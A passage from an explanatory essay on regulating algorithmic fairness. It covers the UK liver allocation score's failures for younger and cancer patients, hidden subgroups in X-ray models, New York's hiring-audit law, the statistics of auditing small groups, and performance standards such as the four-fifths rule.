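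Later researchers have tried to put the delayed effect into the objective. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a model with an unfair long-term effect below a tolerance the developer sets, say 5%. Given enough training data, the algorithm will find a fair model if one exists, but a group that supplies 2% of the cases may take years to supply enough.

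*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of this research, describes related methods that use what happened to people after earlier decisions to estimate the delayed effect. A law requiring such an objective would therefore need much the same follow-up records as an outcome audit.

### The UK's liver allocation score

The UK's scheme for offering donated livers is a well-documented case of a public body choosing the quantity to maximise. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation there, introduced the scheme nationally in March 2018. For each available liver, a computer estimates how long every suitable adult on the waiting list would live with that liver and without it. The difference is called the Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The scheme covers livers from donors who died of brain injuries,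 while transplant centres still decide who gets livers from donors whose hearts had stopped.

The designers considered three goals, which the British Liver Trust, a charity, explains for patients. They could put the sickest people first (need), favour those who would live longest after a transplant (utility), or favour those whose lives a transplant would extend the most (benefit). They chose benefit, which combines the other two.

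In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues tested the options on the records of past patients that they had not used to build the model. They compared deaths on the waiting list and years of life under each option, and the benefit score performed best. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and patients lived longer after joining the list. So the score was chosen carefully, by people with no profit to gain, and it improved the average outcome.

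#### Younger patients

The score counts survival only over five years, because its designers did not have longer follow-up data readily available. For example, a 30-year-old who would live 3 years without a transplant and 35 with one would gain 32 years. A 62-year-old who would live 9 months without a transplant and 15 years with one would gain about 14. Under the five-year limit, those gains shrink to 2 years and 4¼ years, so the older patient gets priority.

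Estimates based on 1,808 patients whom doctors assessed in Edinburgh, supplemented with synthetic data, show a similar pattern. The two age groups in the table were about equally ill.

| Median estimate, in days | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

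Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that, because the formula caps predicted survival after transplant at five years, most groups of patients are predicted to survive about 4.5 years, and this part of the score hardly varies. The ranking therefore depends mostly on need, meaning who would die soonest without a liver, even though NHS Blood and Transplant had set out to maximise benefit.

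According to TechInformed, which relays BBC reporting, patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. The gap has since grown to 156 days by one figure in the report and to more than 200 by another. A liver specialist in Birmingham told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures suggest a less absolute barrier, with many younger patients likely to get an offer only if they were very ill. The *Financial Times* also found that doctors could not override the score and patients could not appeal.

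According to agediscrimination.info, NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it makes tough choices to save as many lives as possible. This defence has some merit, because younger patients survive longer without a transplant, and death rates evened out across age groups after the score was introduced. But deaths on the waiting list are only part of the harm, and the score gives no weight to quality of life. Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, told the BBC that younger patients deteriorate while they wait, which makes a later transplant less likely to succeed. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, one patient who waited more than three years describes being too ill to work or do anything but sleep on the sofa.

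A patient group had warned officials about the five-year cap in 2015, three years before the scheme began, so the fault was visible in the target before there were any results.

#### Patients with liver cancer

The other fault was harder to see. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reports that patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score in its first three years. These patients were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they had died or become too ill for a transplant.

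To find out why, the researchers created simulated patients with chronic liver disease and added a tumour to each, changing nothing else. The score predicted that a small tumour would roughly double a patient's survival without a transplant. Because the formula subtracts that survival, adding the tumour lowered the patient's chance of an offer.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest an explanation. The score's designers built separate statistical models for patients with and without cancer, using different data for each, and the cancer patients in those data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable on its own, and the absurdity appeared only when someone ran the same patient's data through both.

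Others have disputed this criticism. A comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay cites a reply in *The Lancet* by Raj and colleagues, who argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify a lower priority for some of them, but not a prediction that a tumour will lengthen a particular patient's life.

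A quarter of the adults who join the list for a planned transplant are about 46 or younger, and 18% have this type of cancer. A fixed formula can evidently fail groups this large for years while the average improves.

#### Changes since 2018

In spring 2021 NHS Blood and Transplant's liver advisers agreed to base the score on more recent patients, after an attempted update produced what one of the organisation's papers called "unexpected results". The new estimates took effect in October 2022 and included a correction for cancer patients. In May 2023 the organisation also removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the models for patients without cancer. Two years later, the patient organisations were still asking whether the cancer correction had worked.

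NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives results up to 2025. Before the scheme, 10% or 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. This fell to 6% in the scheme's first year, then was 12% for those who joined in the first pandemic year and 8% for those who joined in 2023/24. The share who got a transplant within a year rose from 71% to 74% and then fell to 61%. The pandemic disrupted transplants for months and donors also changed, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the score.

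A formal review followed in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS: Our Response to the Review* quotes several of its draft recommendations, including that the new system should not use age as an unadjusted variable, should measure need by more than the risk of death, and should let patients appeal. The charity, which represents patients with a disease that often strikes people in their thirties, also objects that NHS Blood and Transplant had left some agreed changes undone for more than five years. In December 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025) that the review was complete and implementation was about to begin.

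So a formula can be slow to change even when no legislature has to amend it.

### Groups that nobody has recorded

A developer cannot give a group more weight unless someone has recorded who belongs to it. Officials at least had that information for the liver patients, because they knew how old the patients were and which of them had cancer.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a dangerous example in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labeled for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a model trained on the collection and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. In the test images, 80% of patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain.

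The model's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, in line with published results. It was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, which suggests that the model had partly learned to recognise the drain. But the patients without a drain were the ones who needed a diagnosis, because a collapsed lung is usually harmless once treated but can kill if left untreated.

A worst-group objective would not have corrected this if the developer had taken its groups from hospital records, because those groups would have been based on things like age and sex. The collection had no label for drains until the radiologist added one.

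Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such groups. Specialists can list the important subtypes in advance and label the test images accordingly, as they did with the hip fractures. This is thorough, but they will miss any subtype they do not think of, and new treatments can make the list outdated. They can also look for a pattern in the model's mistakes, which is how the radiologist found the drains, but a very rare subtype may produce too few mistakes for anyone to notice.

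They can also have a computer sort the images into clusters by how the model represents them internally, and compare the clusters' error rates. This worked well for the collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and only 17% of those in the high-error cluster. It found almost nothing in the bone and joint X-rays, where hardware appeared in 26% of one cluster and 29% of the other.

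*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason clustering can fail. Training leads a network to ignore details that seem irrelevant to its task, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. If those details cause the errors, the network's internal representation may no longer contain the information needed to find them. Hospitals do not usually log such details either. *Beyond Metadata* proposes another search method, CAPRA, for cases where the records are incomplete. CAPRA is meant to find the groups that methods like GroupDRO need, so a developer would use it together with such a method.

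Groups become smaller when characteristics are combined. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 possible groups, so 100,000 patients would supply fewer than 100 for each on average. Someone has to choose which combinations matter. Auditors also face this choice, but they can revise their list more easily than a legislature can.

### When a mandate helps a small group

Firms also neglect small groups when the law does not prescribe an objective. The usual training loss is an average, and no law required it for the X-ray models or for the care-management software that underestimated Black patients' needs. If every error costs a firm the same, it will choose model A voluntarily, and mandating the average would make no difference to the group. The mandate would do harm where someone wanted to choose model B and the law forbade it.

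Doctors' discretion has sometimes protected patients whom the liver score disadvantages. Transplant centres allocate some livers themselves, and PSC Support calls these a "lifeline" for some of its members because doctors can give them to people who wait too long under the national formula. This protection depends on doctors who know their patients and want to help them, and a lender has less reason to make exceptions for applicants it has never met.

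Where nobody has that incentive, a mandate can help, as in the liver scheme. About 8% of adults joining the list for a planned transplant need one for unusual reasons that the score cannot assess, such as unbearable itching. The scheme reserves a randomly chosen 10% of the livers that reach this stage for these patients, and ranks the patients by waiting time instead of predicted benefit. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, 491 of 4,910 livers went into this pool, and these patients received about 8% of the transplants that resulted from named offers at this stage.

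The reserved share does not require an accurate prediction for each patient, and it prevents the larger group from crowding out the smaller one. Patients may still wait a long time. One patient with severe itching told PSC Support that it took two years to get a liver, partly because of a rare blood group.

Children who need hearts are getting similar protection. Under the UK's old rules, they came behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and waited five times as long as adults did. After pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced on 2 December that it would give children much higher priority from the following week (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026). Children are easy to identify, and their longer waits had already been measured. Those are good conditions for a mandate, though the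 old rules this one corrected were also a mandate.

The benefit of correcting a score may not last. The United States revised its own liver transplant score, MELD, partly to remove a disadvantage for women. HCPLive (2026) describes a study of more than 60,000 candidates, 40% of them women, which found that women's chances of a good offer and a transplant rose relative to men's soon after the change but later returned to about where they had been. Someone therefore has to keep measuring results after a correction, even if it works at first.

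If a regulator wants to protect a small group through the objective, giving the group a stated weight or a reserved share is usually safer than requiring equal error rates or the lowest possible worst-group error. To use either a weight or a share, the regulator must know who is in the group and have a target that captures what its members stand to lose. More weight on the five-year liver score would have done little for a 30-year-old whose main benefit came after year five.

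A weight also helps only if a better model is possible. If the best available models have error rates of either 5% for the larger group and 26% for the smaller, or 24% and 25%, changing the formula mostly moves errors from one group of patients to the other. The smaller group needs clearer scans or more training examples, which cost money.

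## Auditing outcomes

New York City has required outcome audits of hiring software since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, an employer that uses software to score or screen applicants must commission an independent "bias audit" every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes the law as the first to require audits of algorithms for bias.

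### The decisions behind an audit

Suppose a retailer uses such software to choose which of 10,000 applicants to interview. It selects 1,500 of the 5,000 men (30%) and 1,000 of the 4,000 women (25%). The other 1,000 applicants did not state their sex. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.83, just above the four-fifths threshold below which US employment guidelines treat a ratio as a warning sign.

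Somebody had to make several choices before the auditor could calculate that number.

| Decision | New York's choice | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Whose outcomes? | Applicants of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two | Older or disabled applicants |
| Which measure? | Share selected, or share with above-median scores | Share of qualified applicants selected |
| Compared with what? | The category with the highest rate | The employer's results before it used software |
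| Which data? | Mainly records of past applicants | Follow-up of how people did in the job |
| Who measures? | An independent auditor hired by the employer | A public agency |
| What follows from a bad result? | Publication | An order to repair or withdraw the software |

The measure an auditor uses can hide disparities. If the software gives scores, according to CIO Dive, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates a "scoring rate" for each category, which is the share of its members above that median. But an employer may interview only the top 5% of applicants, and nearly all of them could be men even if men and women had identical scoring rates.

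The impact ratio compares groups with each other, so it would not change if the software halved everyone's chance of an interview. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want auditors to ask what would happen without automation, who chose the system's objective and which alternatives they considered. Otherwise, they argue, an audit can certify an unequal policy, as would have happened if auditors had checked only how well the care-management software predicted costs. They want auditors to make the choice of objective visible to people who can challenge it, but not to choose the objective themselves.

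### Outcomes that nobody observes

New York's measures need no follow-up, because the employer knows at once whom it selected. An auditor who wants to count mistakes has to know what happened to people later, and that information is often missing for those who were not selected, a problem known as selective labels.

Suppose a lender approves 600 of a group's 1,000 applicants, and 570 of those 600 repay. An auditor wants to know what share of the group's applicants who would repay a loan got one. If all 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, the share is 100%. If all 400 would have repaid, it is 570 of 970, or 59%. The lender's records are consistent with both figures and with many in between.

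One solution is to assume that, apart from chance, the recorded details account for who got a loan. If the lender approved one in four applicants with a given record, the auditor can count each approved applicant four times to represent the rest. The 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues on selective labels shows how to calculate the trade-off between accuracy and fairness this way, along with its margin of error. The assumption fails if loan officers also relied on something they did not record, such as how an applicant came across in person.

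Liu and colleagues' test for whether a better model exists needs no such assumption. It counts the existing model as right about everyone whose outcome is unknown, which is the least favourable case for an alternative. Suppose a model refuses all 100 applicants with a certain kind of record, but staff override it and lend to 70 of them, of whom 60 repay and 10 default. Even if the other 30 would all have defaulted, refusing everyone would be wrong 60 times and approving everyone 40 times. Approving them is therefore more accurate whatever the 30 would have done. The researchers prove that an alternative model that is better for both groups in the least favourable case is better in every other case.

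This method can draw a firm conclusion from incomplete records, but it has two limits for lending. It counts a wrong refusal and a bad loan as equally serious, whereas a default usually costs a lender far more than a repaid loan earns. It also requires that the lender approved some applicants with every kind of record, and that some of these borrowers repaid and others defaulted. A lender that refuses everyone with a score below 600 has no such data on those applicants. The auditor could then ask it to lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If 20% of them would default, 100 such loans would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 8 percentage points, and about 20 of the loans would end in default.

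### Estimating race from names and addresses

US law bars lenders from collecting applicants' race or ethnicity for credit cards, car loans or student loans, but allows it for mortgages. Health insurers also lack this information for most of their members. Auditors often estimate race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses census data to calculate the probability that a person with a given surname and address belongs to each racial group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, used this method in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers.

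*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that an auditor who has to estimate a disparity without knowing each person's protected class, such as race, can generally establish only a range for its size. For example, an auditor who knows the racial make-up of loan applicants from each of two areas, but not the race of any individual, can generally give only a range for the difference in approval rates between racial groups.

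| | White applicants | Black applicants | Loans approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 95 | 5 | 80 |
| Area 2 | 5 | 95 | 50 |

If race made no difference to approval within each area, the lender approved 78.5% of White applicants and 51.5% of Black applicants, a gap of 27 percentage points. If it instead approved all five Black applicants in area 1 and none of the five White applicants in area 2, the gap was 20 points. The opposite pattern would make it 40. Even the smallest possible gap is therefore substantial. But if each area's applicants were half White and half Black, the same number of approvals in each area could produce a gap of up to 70 points in favor of either group.

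Kallus and colleagues recommend that auditors report the whole range. This seems right, since a firm can easily attack a single figure. When researchers compared estimated race with recorded race in mortgage data, the estimates tended to exaggerate the disparity.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires auditors to publish the number of people whose race or sex is unknown, but does not ask them to estimate either. That number matters because, if the retailer's 1,000 applicants of unknown sex were all women whom the software rejected, the true impact ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.83.

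### Models that change after the audit

A thorough audit can take several months, and the firm may want to update its model before the auditor has finished. An earlier proposal would have stopped the firm from changing the model's decisions on the cases in the audit. But Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, point out that this would keep so many decisions unchanged that the firm could hardly change the model.

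In the researchers' alternative, the firm tells the auditor which kinds of model it might switch to. The auditor then works out which of those models would leave the gap in selection rates between groups unchanged, and the firm can adopt any of them. The researchers prove that the auditor can do this for any finite list of models, but not for families of models flexible enough to fit any pattern. Even where the method works, the gap can change if different people start to apply.

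deVadoss takes a stricter approach, in which a pass covers one fixed version of a system for a limited time and any change requires a new audit. Repeated audits create a statistical problem, because each is another chance for a bad system to pass by luck. In one of his simulations, a firm went through 24 audits in a row, each with at most a 5% chance of passing a system that failed too often. In 23% of the simulated histories, at least one bad system passed. Halving the permitted chance of error at each new audit cut this to 1%, but then only 21% of the good systems passed, compared with 94% before. A regulator that demands a new audit after every update will have to choose between these two kinds of mistake.

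### Harm that takes years to appear

An auditor who wants the two-year default rate on loans made in 2026 must wait until the end of 2028, by which time the lender may have replaced its model several times. Verma, Padh and Thelisson warn in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that an audit after deployment can delay a remedy while the harm spreads.

US drug regulation offers one way to act sooner. Regulators can approve some medicines for serious illnesses on early evidence, require further studies, and withdraw approval if those studies fail to confirm a benefit. deVadoss cites this as a model for permission to use AI. A financial regulator could likewise let a lender keep using a model if few borrowers miss payments in the first six months, provided someone checks the same borrowers again after two years.

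The early measure can mislead in the same way as a badly chosen target variable. If borrowers in a small group usually keep up with payments for a year and then fall behind, the six-month figures will look fine. The five-year limit in the UK's liver score similarly hid young patients' gains.

The auditor also needs a comparison group to separate the model's effects from those of a recession. The auditor could compare applicants just above the lender's cut-off with those just below it, who are similar except that only the first group got loans. Credit files might then show whether the loans left people better or worse off. This comparison is possible only if the lender has kept each applicant's score and the cut-off that applied at the time.

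### An audit that needs no knowledge of the objective

Auditors can check compliance with some rules without knowing a system's objective or tracking people over time. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) presents a test for rules that require a platform to treat two kinds of user similarly, such as a rule that a user's politics should not affect which articles giving medical advice on COVID-19 they are shown.

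The auditor invents two users who are identical except for their politics and has the platform's algorithm produce a feed for each. The auditor then fits the same kind of statistical model to both feeds, which gives one set of estimated parameters, *θ*, for the first feed and another, *θ*′, for the second. The platform fails if

(*θ* − *θ*′)ᵀ *I*(*θ*) (*θ* − *θ*′) ≥ (2/*m*) × *χ*²<sub>*r*</sub>(1 − *ε*),

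where *m* is the number of posts in each feed and *r* is the number of parameters. *I*(*θ*), the Fisher information, measures how precisely a feed reveals the parameters. On the right, *χ*² is a standard statistical threshold, and *ε* is the chance of accusing a compliant platform that the auditor is willing to accept.

In the simplest case, the auditor scores every post on a scale from left-wing to right-wing and compares the two feeds' average scores. With 100 posts in each feed, a standard deviation of 1 and *ε* set at 5%, the platform fails if the averages differ by about 0.28 or more.

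The method does not use real people's data, and the auditor can repeat it whenever the algorithm changes. To connect feeds with people's decisions, Cen and Shah imagine the "most gullible user", who believes exactly what the feed implies. If even this user would reach nearly the same beliefs from either feed, other people's decisions should hardly differ. Their proof assumes that the posts are independent draws from a well-behaved family of distributions. The guarantee is exact only as feeds become very long, so the test can miss real differences between short feeds.

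A platform can also pass by making its feeds more varied. If the standard deviation in the example doubles to 2, the averages can differ by up to 0.55 and the platform will still pass. Cen and Shah see this as an advantage because it encourages platforms to mix viewpoints. They also show that, under some conditions, a platform can pass without reducing whatever it is trying to maximise. Some regulators might object that the two averages need not move closer together.

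The test detects only differences between users, so a platform that showed everyone the same false medical advice would pass. It also measures how the system treats invented people, so somebody would still have to find out whether real users were harmed. An auditor who tests many pairs also needs to allow for chance, because with *ε* at 5%, a compliant platform would fail on about 5 of every 100 pairs.

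### The price of checking a small group

Suppose a regulator allows a system to fail in at most 5% of cases. The system fails 4% of the time for the majority and 30% of the time for a group that makes up 2% of cases. Its overall failure rate is 0.98 × 4% + 0.02 × 30% = 4.52%, so it passes.

deVadoss's Proposition 4 gives the general condition. Let *τ* be the limit, *p*<sub>0</sub> the failure rate for everyone outside the group, *p*<sub>G</sub> the group's failure rate and *m* the group's share of cases. The overall rate stays below the limit whenever

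*m* < (*τ* − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / (*p*<sub>G</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>).

In this example the right-hand side is 1/26, so the system would pass whenever the group makes up less than about 3.8% of cases. If a group made up 1% of cases, the system could fail it every time and the overall failure rate would still be 4.96%.

The remedy is to check the group's own failure rate, which takes a large random sample. Suppose the audit allows no failures. If the group's true failure rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* random cases would be 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which first drops below 5% when *n* is 59. An auditor who finds no failures in 59 randomly chosen cases from the group can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 5%.

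Only one case in 50 belongs to the group, so a random sample needs about 59 / 0.02 = 2,950 cases to contain 59 from the group on average. A sample of that size has only about an even chance of containing at least 59. To be 95% sure of getting that many, the auditor would have to draw about 3,600 cases.

This test is also harsh, because a system that failed only 2% of the time for the group would have a 30% chance of getting through 59 cases without a failure. A fairer audit allows a few failures and examines more cases. deVadoss calculates that the auditor needs 312 cases from the group to give such a system an 80% chance of passing, at a slightly stricter confidence level of 97.5%. The total size of a random sample is 312 divided by the group's share, so halving the share doubles the sample.

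Keeping the 5% limit, he also calculated how often an ordinary audit, which looks only at the overall failure rate, would pass a system that fails 15% of the time for the group and 2% of the time for everyone else.

| Group's share of cases | Chance of passing an audit of 400 cases | Chance of passing an audit of 1,600 cases | Random sample needed to check the group itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | Almost 100% | 31,200 |
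| 2% | 80% | Almost 100% | 15,600 |
| 5% | 63% | Almost 100% | 6,240 |
| 10% | 33% | 91% | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4% | 9% | 1,560 |

A larger audit makes the problem worse. The true overall rate is below 5%, so the more cases the auditor examines, the more likely the system is to pass.

Checking several groups requires still more cases, because each group gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. To keep the total chance of a mistake at 5% across ten groups, an auditor could allow 0.5% for each, and would need 104 cases without a failure from every group instead of 59. The regulator should also name the groups before the audit, since anyone who chooses them afterwards can pick the ones that give the desired result.

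#### Sampling small groups separately

An auditor can avoid most of this expense by choosing more cases from the small group. *ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026) simulates the difference this makes. The paper's method checks whether models developed on substitute data, such as artificial records, work for the real population. In the simulation, the small group made up 2% of the population and had a true failure rate of 4%, and the auditor had to confirm that the rate was below 10%.

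| Cases examined | From the group, random sample | Chance of confirming | From the group, sampled separately | Chance of confirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | About 10 | 0% | 250 | 97% |
| 1,000 | About 20 | 0% | 500 | 100% |
| 2,500 | About 50 | 9% | 1,000 | 100% |

Even with separate sampling, an auditor may have to look through about 25,000 records to find 500 members of such a group. This is quick if the records already state who belongs to it. If a specialist has to judge whether the system handled each case correctly, the judging usually costs the most, and separate sampling greatly reduces it. If nobody has recorded membership, the auditor must first ask thousands of people or estimate it, for example from surnames.

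To calculate the overall rate, the auditor must also weight each group by its share of the population. In the example with failure rates of 4% and 30%, a sample drawn half from the majority and half from the small group would have a failure rate of 17%, although the true overall rate is 4.52%.

Some groups are too small even for this. If a hospital sees only 20 patients a year with a rare condition, an auditor who examines every case will need about three years to reach 59. Hospitals that use the same software could pool their cases to get an answer sooner, but pooling might hide a problem at one of them.

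### Why incident counts mislead

Counting reported incidents is cheaper than sampling, and the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious ones. But a count doesn't show the error rate unless the total number of cases is also known. Ten wrongly cancelled benefits would be an error rate of 10% among 100 claimants but 0.001% among a million. Counts also miss errors that nobody notices, and a rejected job applicant seldom knows that software was involved.

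deVadoss's Proposition 5 identifies another problem. When a firm withdraws a faulty system, something has to replace it, such as review by staff. Say the system fails at rate *p*<sub>1</sub>. Its replacement fails at a lower rate, *p*<sub>f</sub>, but costs *f* per case in money and delay, measured as a fraction of the harm from one failure. An incident count always favours withdrawal, because it ignores *f*. Withdrawal reduces the total harm only if *f* is less than *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>f</sub>.

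In his simulation, a system handles 2,000 cases, and its failure rate jumps from 2% to 20% halfway through. Staff fail 1% of the time. Keeping the system leads to about 220 failures on average, whereas switching to staff once a monitor raises the alarm cuts them to 41. If *f* is 0.15, the total cost of switching, including staff review, is equivalent to 182 failures, so switching is worthwhile. If *f* is 0.20, the total is 229, slightly worse than keeping the system, even though the number of failures is still 41.

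A regulator can correct for this by also requiring firms to report how many cases they sent to the replacement and how long people waited. Replacing a system may burden people whom its failures did not harm. For example, if a hospital stops using software that misreads scans for one small group, every patient may wait longer for a result. The hospital might do better to send only that group's scans to a doctor.

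### What happened in New York

New York's rule lets auditors leave a category out of the impact-ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The National Law Review notes that the published summary must then give the auditor's reason for the exclusion, the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate. Readers can therefore calculate the missing ratio themselves, though few applicants are likely to do so.

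A minimum number of people per category would make more sense than a minimum share of applicants. An employer with 100,000 applicants could leave out a category of 1,900 people, even though 1,900 people are enough to measure a selection rate of 20% to within about 2 percentage points. An employer with 200 applicants must include a category of 10 people, in which one decision changes the rate by 10 points.

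Most applicants never had an audit to read. Groves and her colleagues interviewed auditors and other experts between June 2023 and January 2024, and found only about 20 employers in the city that had published one. The law covers software only if it replaces human discretion or "substantially assists" it, which broadly means that the software is the main reason for a decision. An employer can argue that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters look at each application and the software only advises them. Groves and her colleagues report that lobbying by large employers and software vendors helped change the rules during drafting, and that the duty to be audited moved from vendors to employers.

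The law also does not require an employer to repair or stop using software that gets a bad audit result. Groves concludes that the law failed to make hiring fairer but had some benefits. It gave auditors a standard test, and some auditors said it had led companies to adopt wider safeguards. One interviewee saw the law as a flawed but necessary first attempt.

The New York State Comptroller later examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller published the findings in December 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible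 violations, where the city had found one.

The city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their software nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Outsiders cannot tell these employers from ones that use no software. The Comptroller also criticised how the city handled complaints, but people can hardly complain about software they do not know about. The city has since ordered its own study through the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which requires a published report on how algorithmic tools affect employees.

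New York's experience is good evidence that a duty to publish achieves little if employers can decide that it does not apply to them. It is much weaker evidence about outcome audits in general, because few audits took place and none could force a change.

### Independence and access

According to the law firm Perkins Coie, New York's auditors must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the software. They also must not work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a direct or significant indirect financial interest in either. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

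Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that a provider should not set the benchmark, select the evidence and decide what counts as success without outside scrutiny. They suggest that regulators approve qualified auditors and make them disclose financial relationships. A regulator could go further by assigning each firm an auditor and paying the auditor from a levy on the industry. Firms would then no longer choose their auditors, although the auditors would still depend on them for information.

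A firm's own audit team can see more than an outsider can, but Verma and colleagues note that the public does not regard internal audits as independent and that firms rarely share the results. External auditors are more credible, but in Groves's interviews they routinely named access to data as their greatest obstacle. The records may be split between the employer and the vendor, and some may not exist because many developers treat documentation as optional and time-consuming. Firms can also influence what auditors see.

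An auditor's access should depend on the question the audit is meant to answer. To calculate New York's impact ratios, an auditor needs only each applicant's category and result. Cen and Shah's test requires permission to run the platform's algorithm on invented users. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender wrongly refused people needs the lender's past scores, cut-offs and staff overrides, as well as later repayment records. Where the evidence contains trade secrets, Ragnedda and Ruiu propose a confidential annex for the regulator and a summary for the public.

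Groves recommends giving regulators the power to inspect companies and demand documents about how they use AI. With that power and enough staff, New York could check employers that have published nothing, instead of waiting for them to declare that the law applies to them.

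## Performance standards

A building code that requires a fire door to be solid timber 45 millimetres thick is a design standard, because it prescribes how to make the door. If the code instead requires the door to hold back a fire for 30 minutes, it is a performance standard, and the manufacturer can use steel, treated glass or a material invented after the code. Rules that prescribe training objectives are design standards for AI.

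The usual argument for performance standards is that they let each firm reach the required level in the cheapest way. Suppose a regulator wants two lenders to halve their wrongful refusals of people with short credit histories. Each lender could buy records of rent payments or build a new model, whichever costs it less.

| | Cost of rent records | Cost of a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Lender A | $100,000 | $400,000 |
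| Lender B | $500,000 | $50,000 |

A law that makes both lenders buy rent records costs them $600,000 in total, and a law that makes both build new models costs $450,000. If the law specifies only the required result, lender A buys the records, lender B builds the model, and the total is $150,000. The regulator does not need to know these costs, and a lender that later finds a cheaper method can switch without asking permission.

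The argument depends on the regulator being able to measure the result it wants and on the firm bearing the cost of the method it picks, and either assumption can fail.

### Pass marks in hiring and medicine

US agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978, in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If an employer hires 60 of 100 male applicants and 45 of 100 female applicants, the women's hiring rate divided by the men's is 45/60 = 0.75. This is below 0.8, so it counts as evidence of adverse impact. The employer could pass by hiring three more women, which would raise the ratio to 0.8, or four fewer men, which would raise it to just over 0.8.

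An employer whose ratio falls below 0.8 can still defend its selection method as job-related. The guidelines also let agencies disregard a low ratio based on only a few applicants, or find adverse impact at a ratio above 0.8 if the difference in selection rates is statistically and practically significant.

The ratio would be unchanged if the employer hired the least able applicants of each sex. It would change, however, if it compared rejections instead of selections. If a first screening passes 99% of men and 95% of women, the ratio is 0.96, which is close to parity, although the screening rejects women at five times the rate of men.

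Medical regulators usually look at errors instead. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI test for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. The software examines photographs of a patient's eyes and indicates whether a primary-care clinic should refer the patient to a specialist, without a doctor interpreting the images.

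Before the main trial, which enrolled 900 patients, the developers committed to two goals. Sensitivity, the share of patients with more than mild disease whom the software detects, had to exceed 85%, and it was 87.2%. Specificity, the share of the other patients whom it correctly clears, had to exceed 82.5%, and it was 90.7%.

A sensitivity goal alone would be useless, because software that referred every patient would meet it. Among 1,000 patients of whom 200 have the disease, a device that barely met both the sensitivity and specificity goals would miss 30 and refer 140 unnecessarily. At the rates measured in its trial, IDx-DR would miss about 26 and refer about 74 unnecessarily.

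Only about 200 patients in the trial had the disease, so the margin of error for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%, and the true sensitivity could have been below the goal. The software also failed to produce a result for about 4% of patients, who are left out of both the sensitivity and specificity figures. A regulator setting a pass mark has to decide whether it applies to the measured figure or to the bottom of the margin of error, and what to do about people the system cannot assess.

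### Meta's housing advertisements

Housing ads on Facebook allow an unusually direct comparison, because one legal settlement regulated the design of the advertising system and a later one regulated its results.

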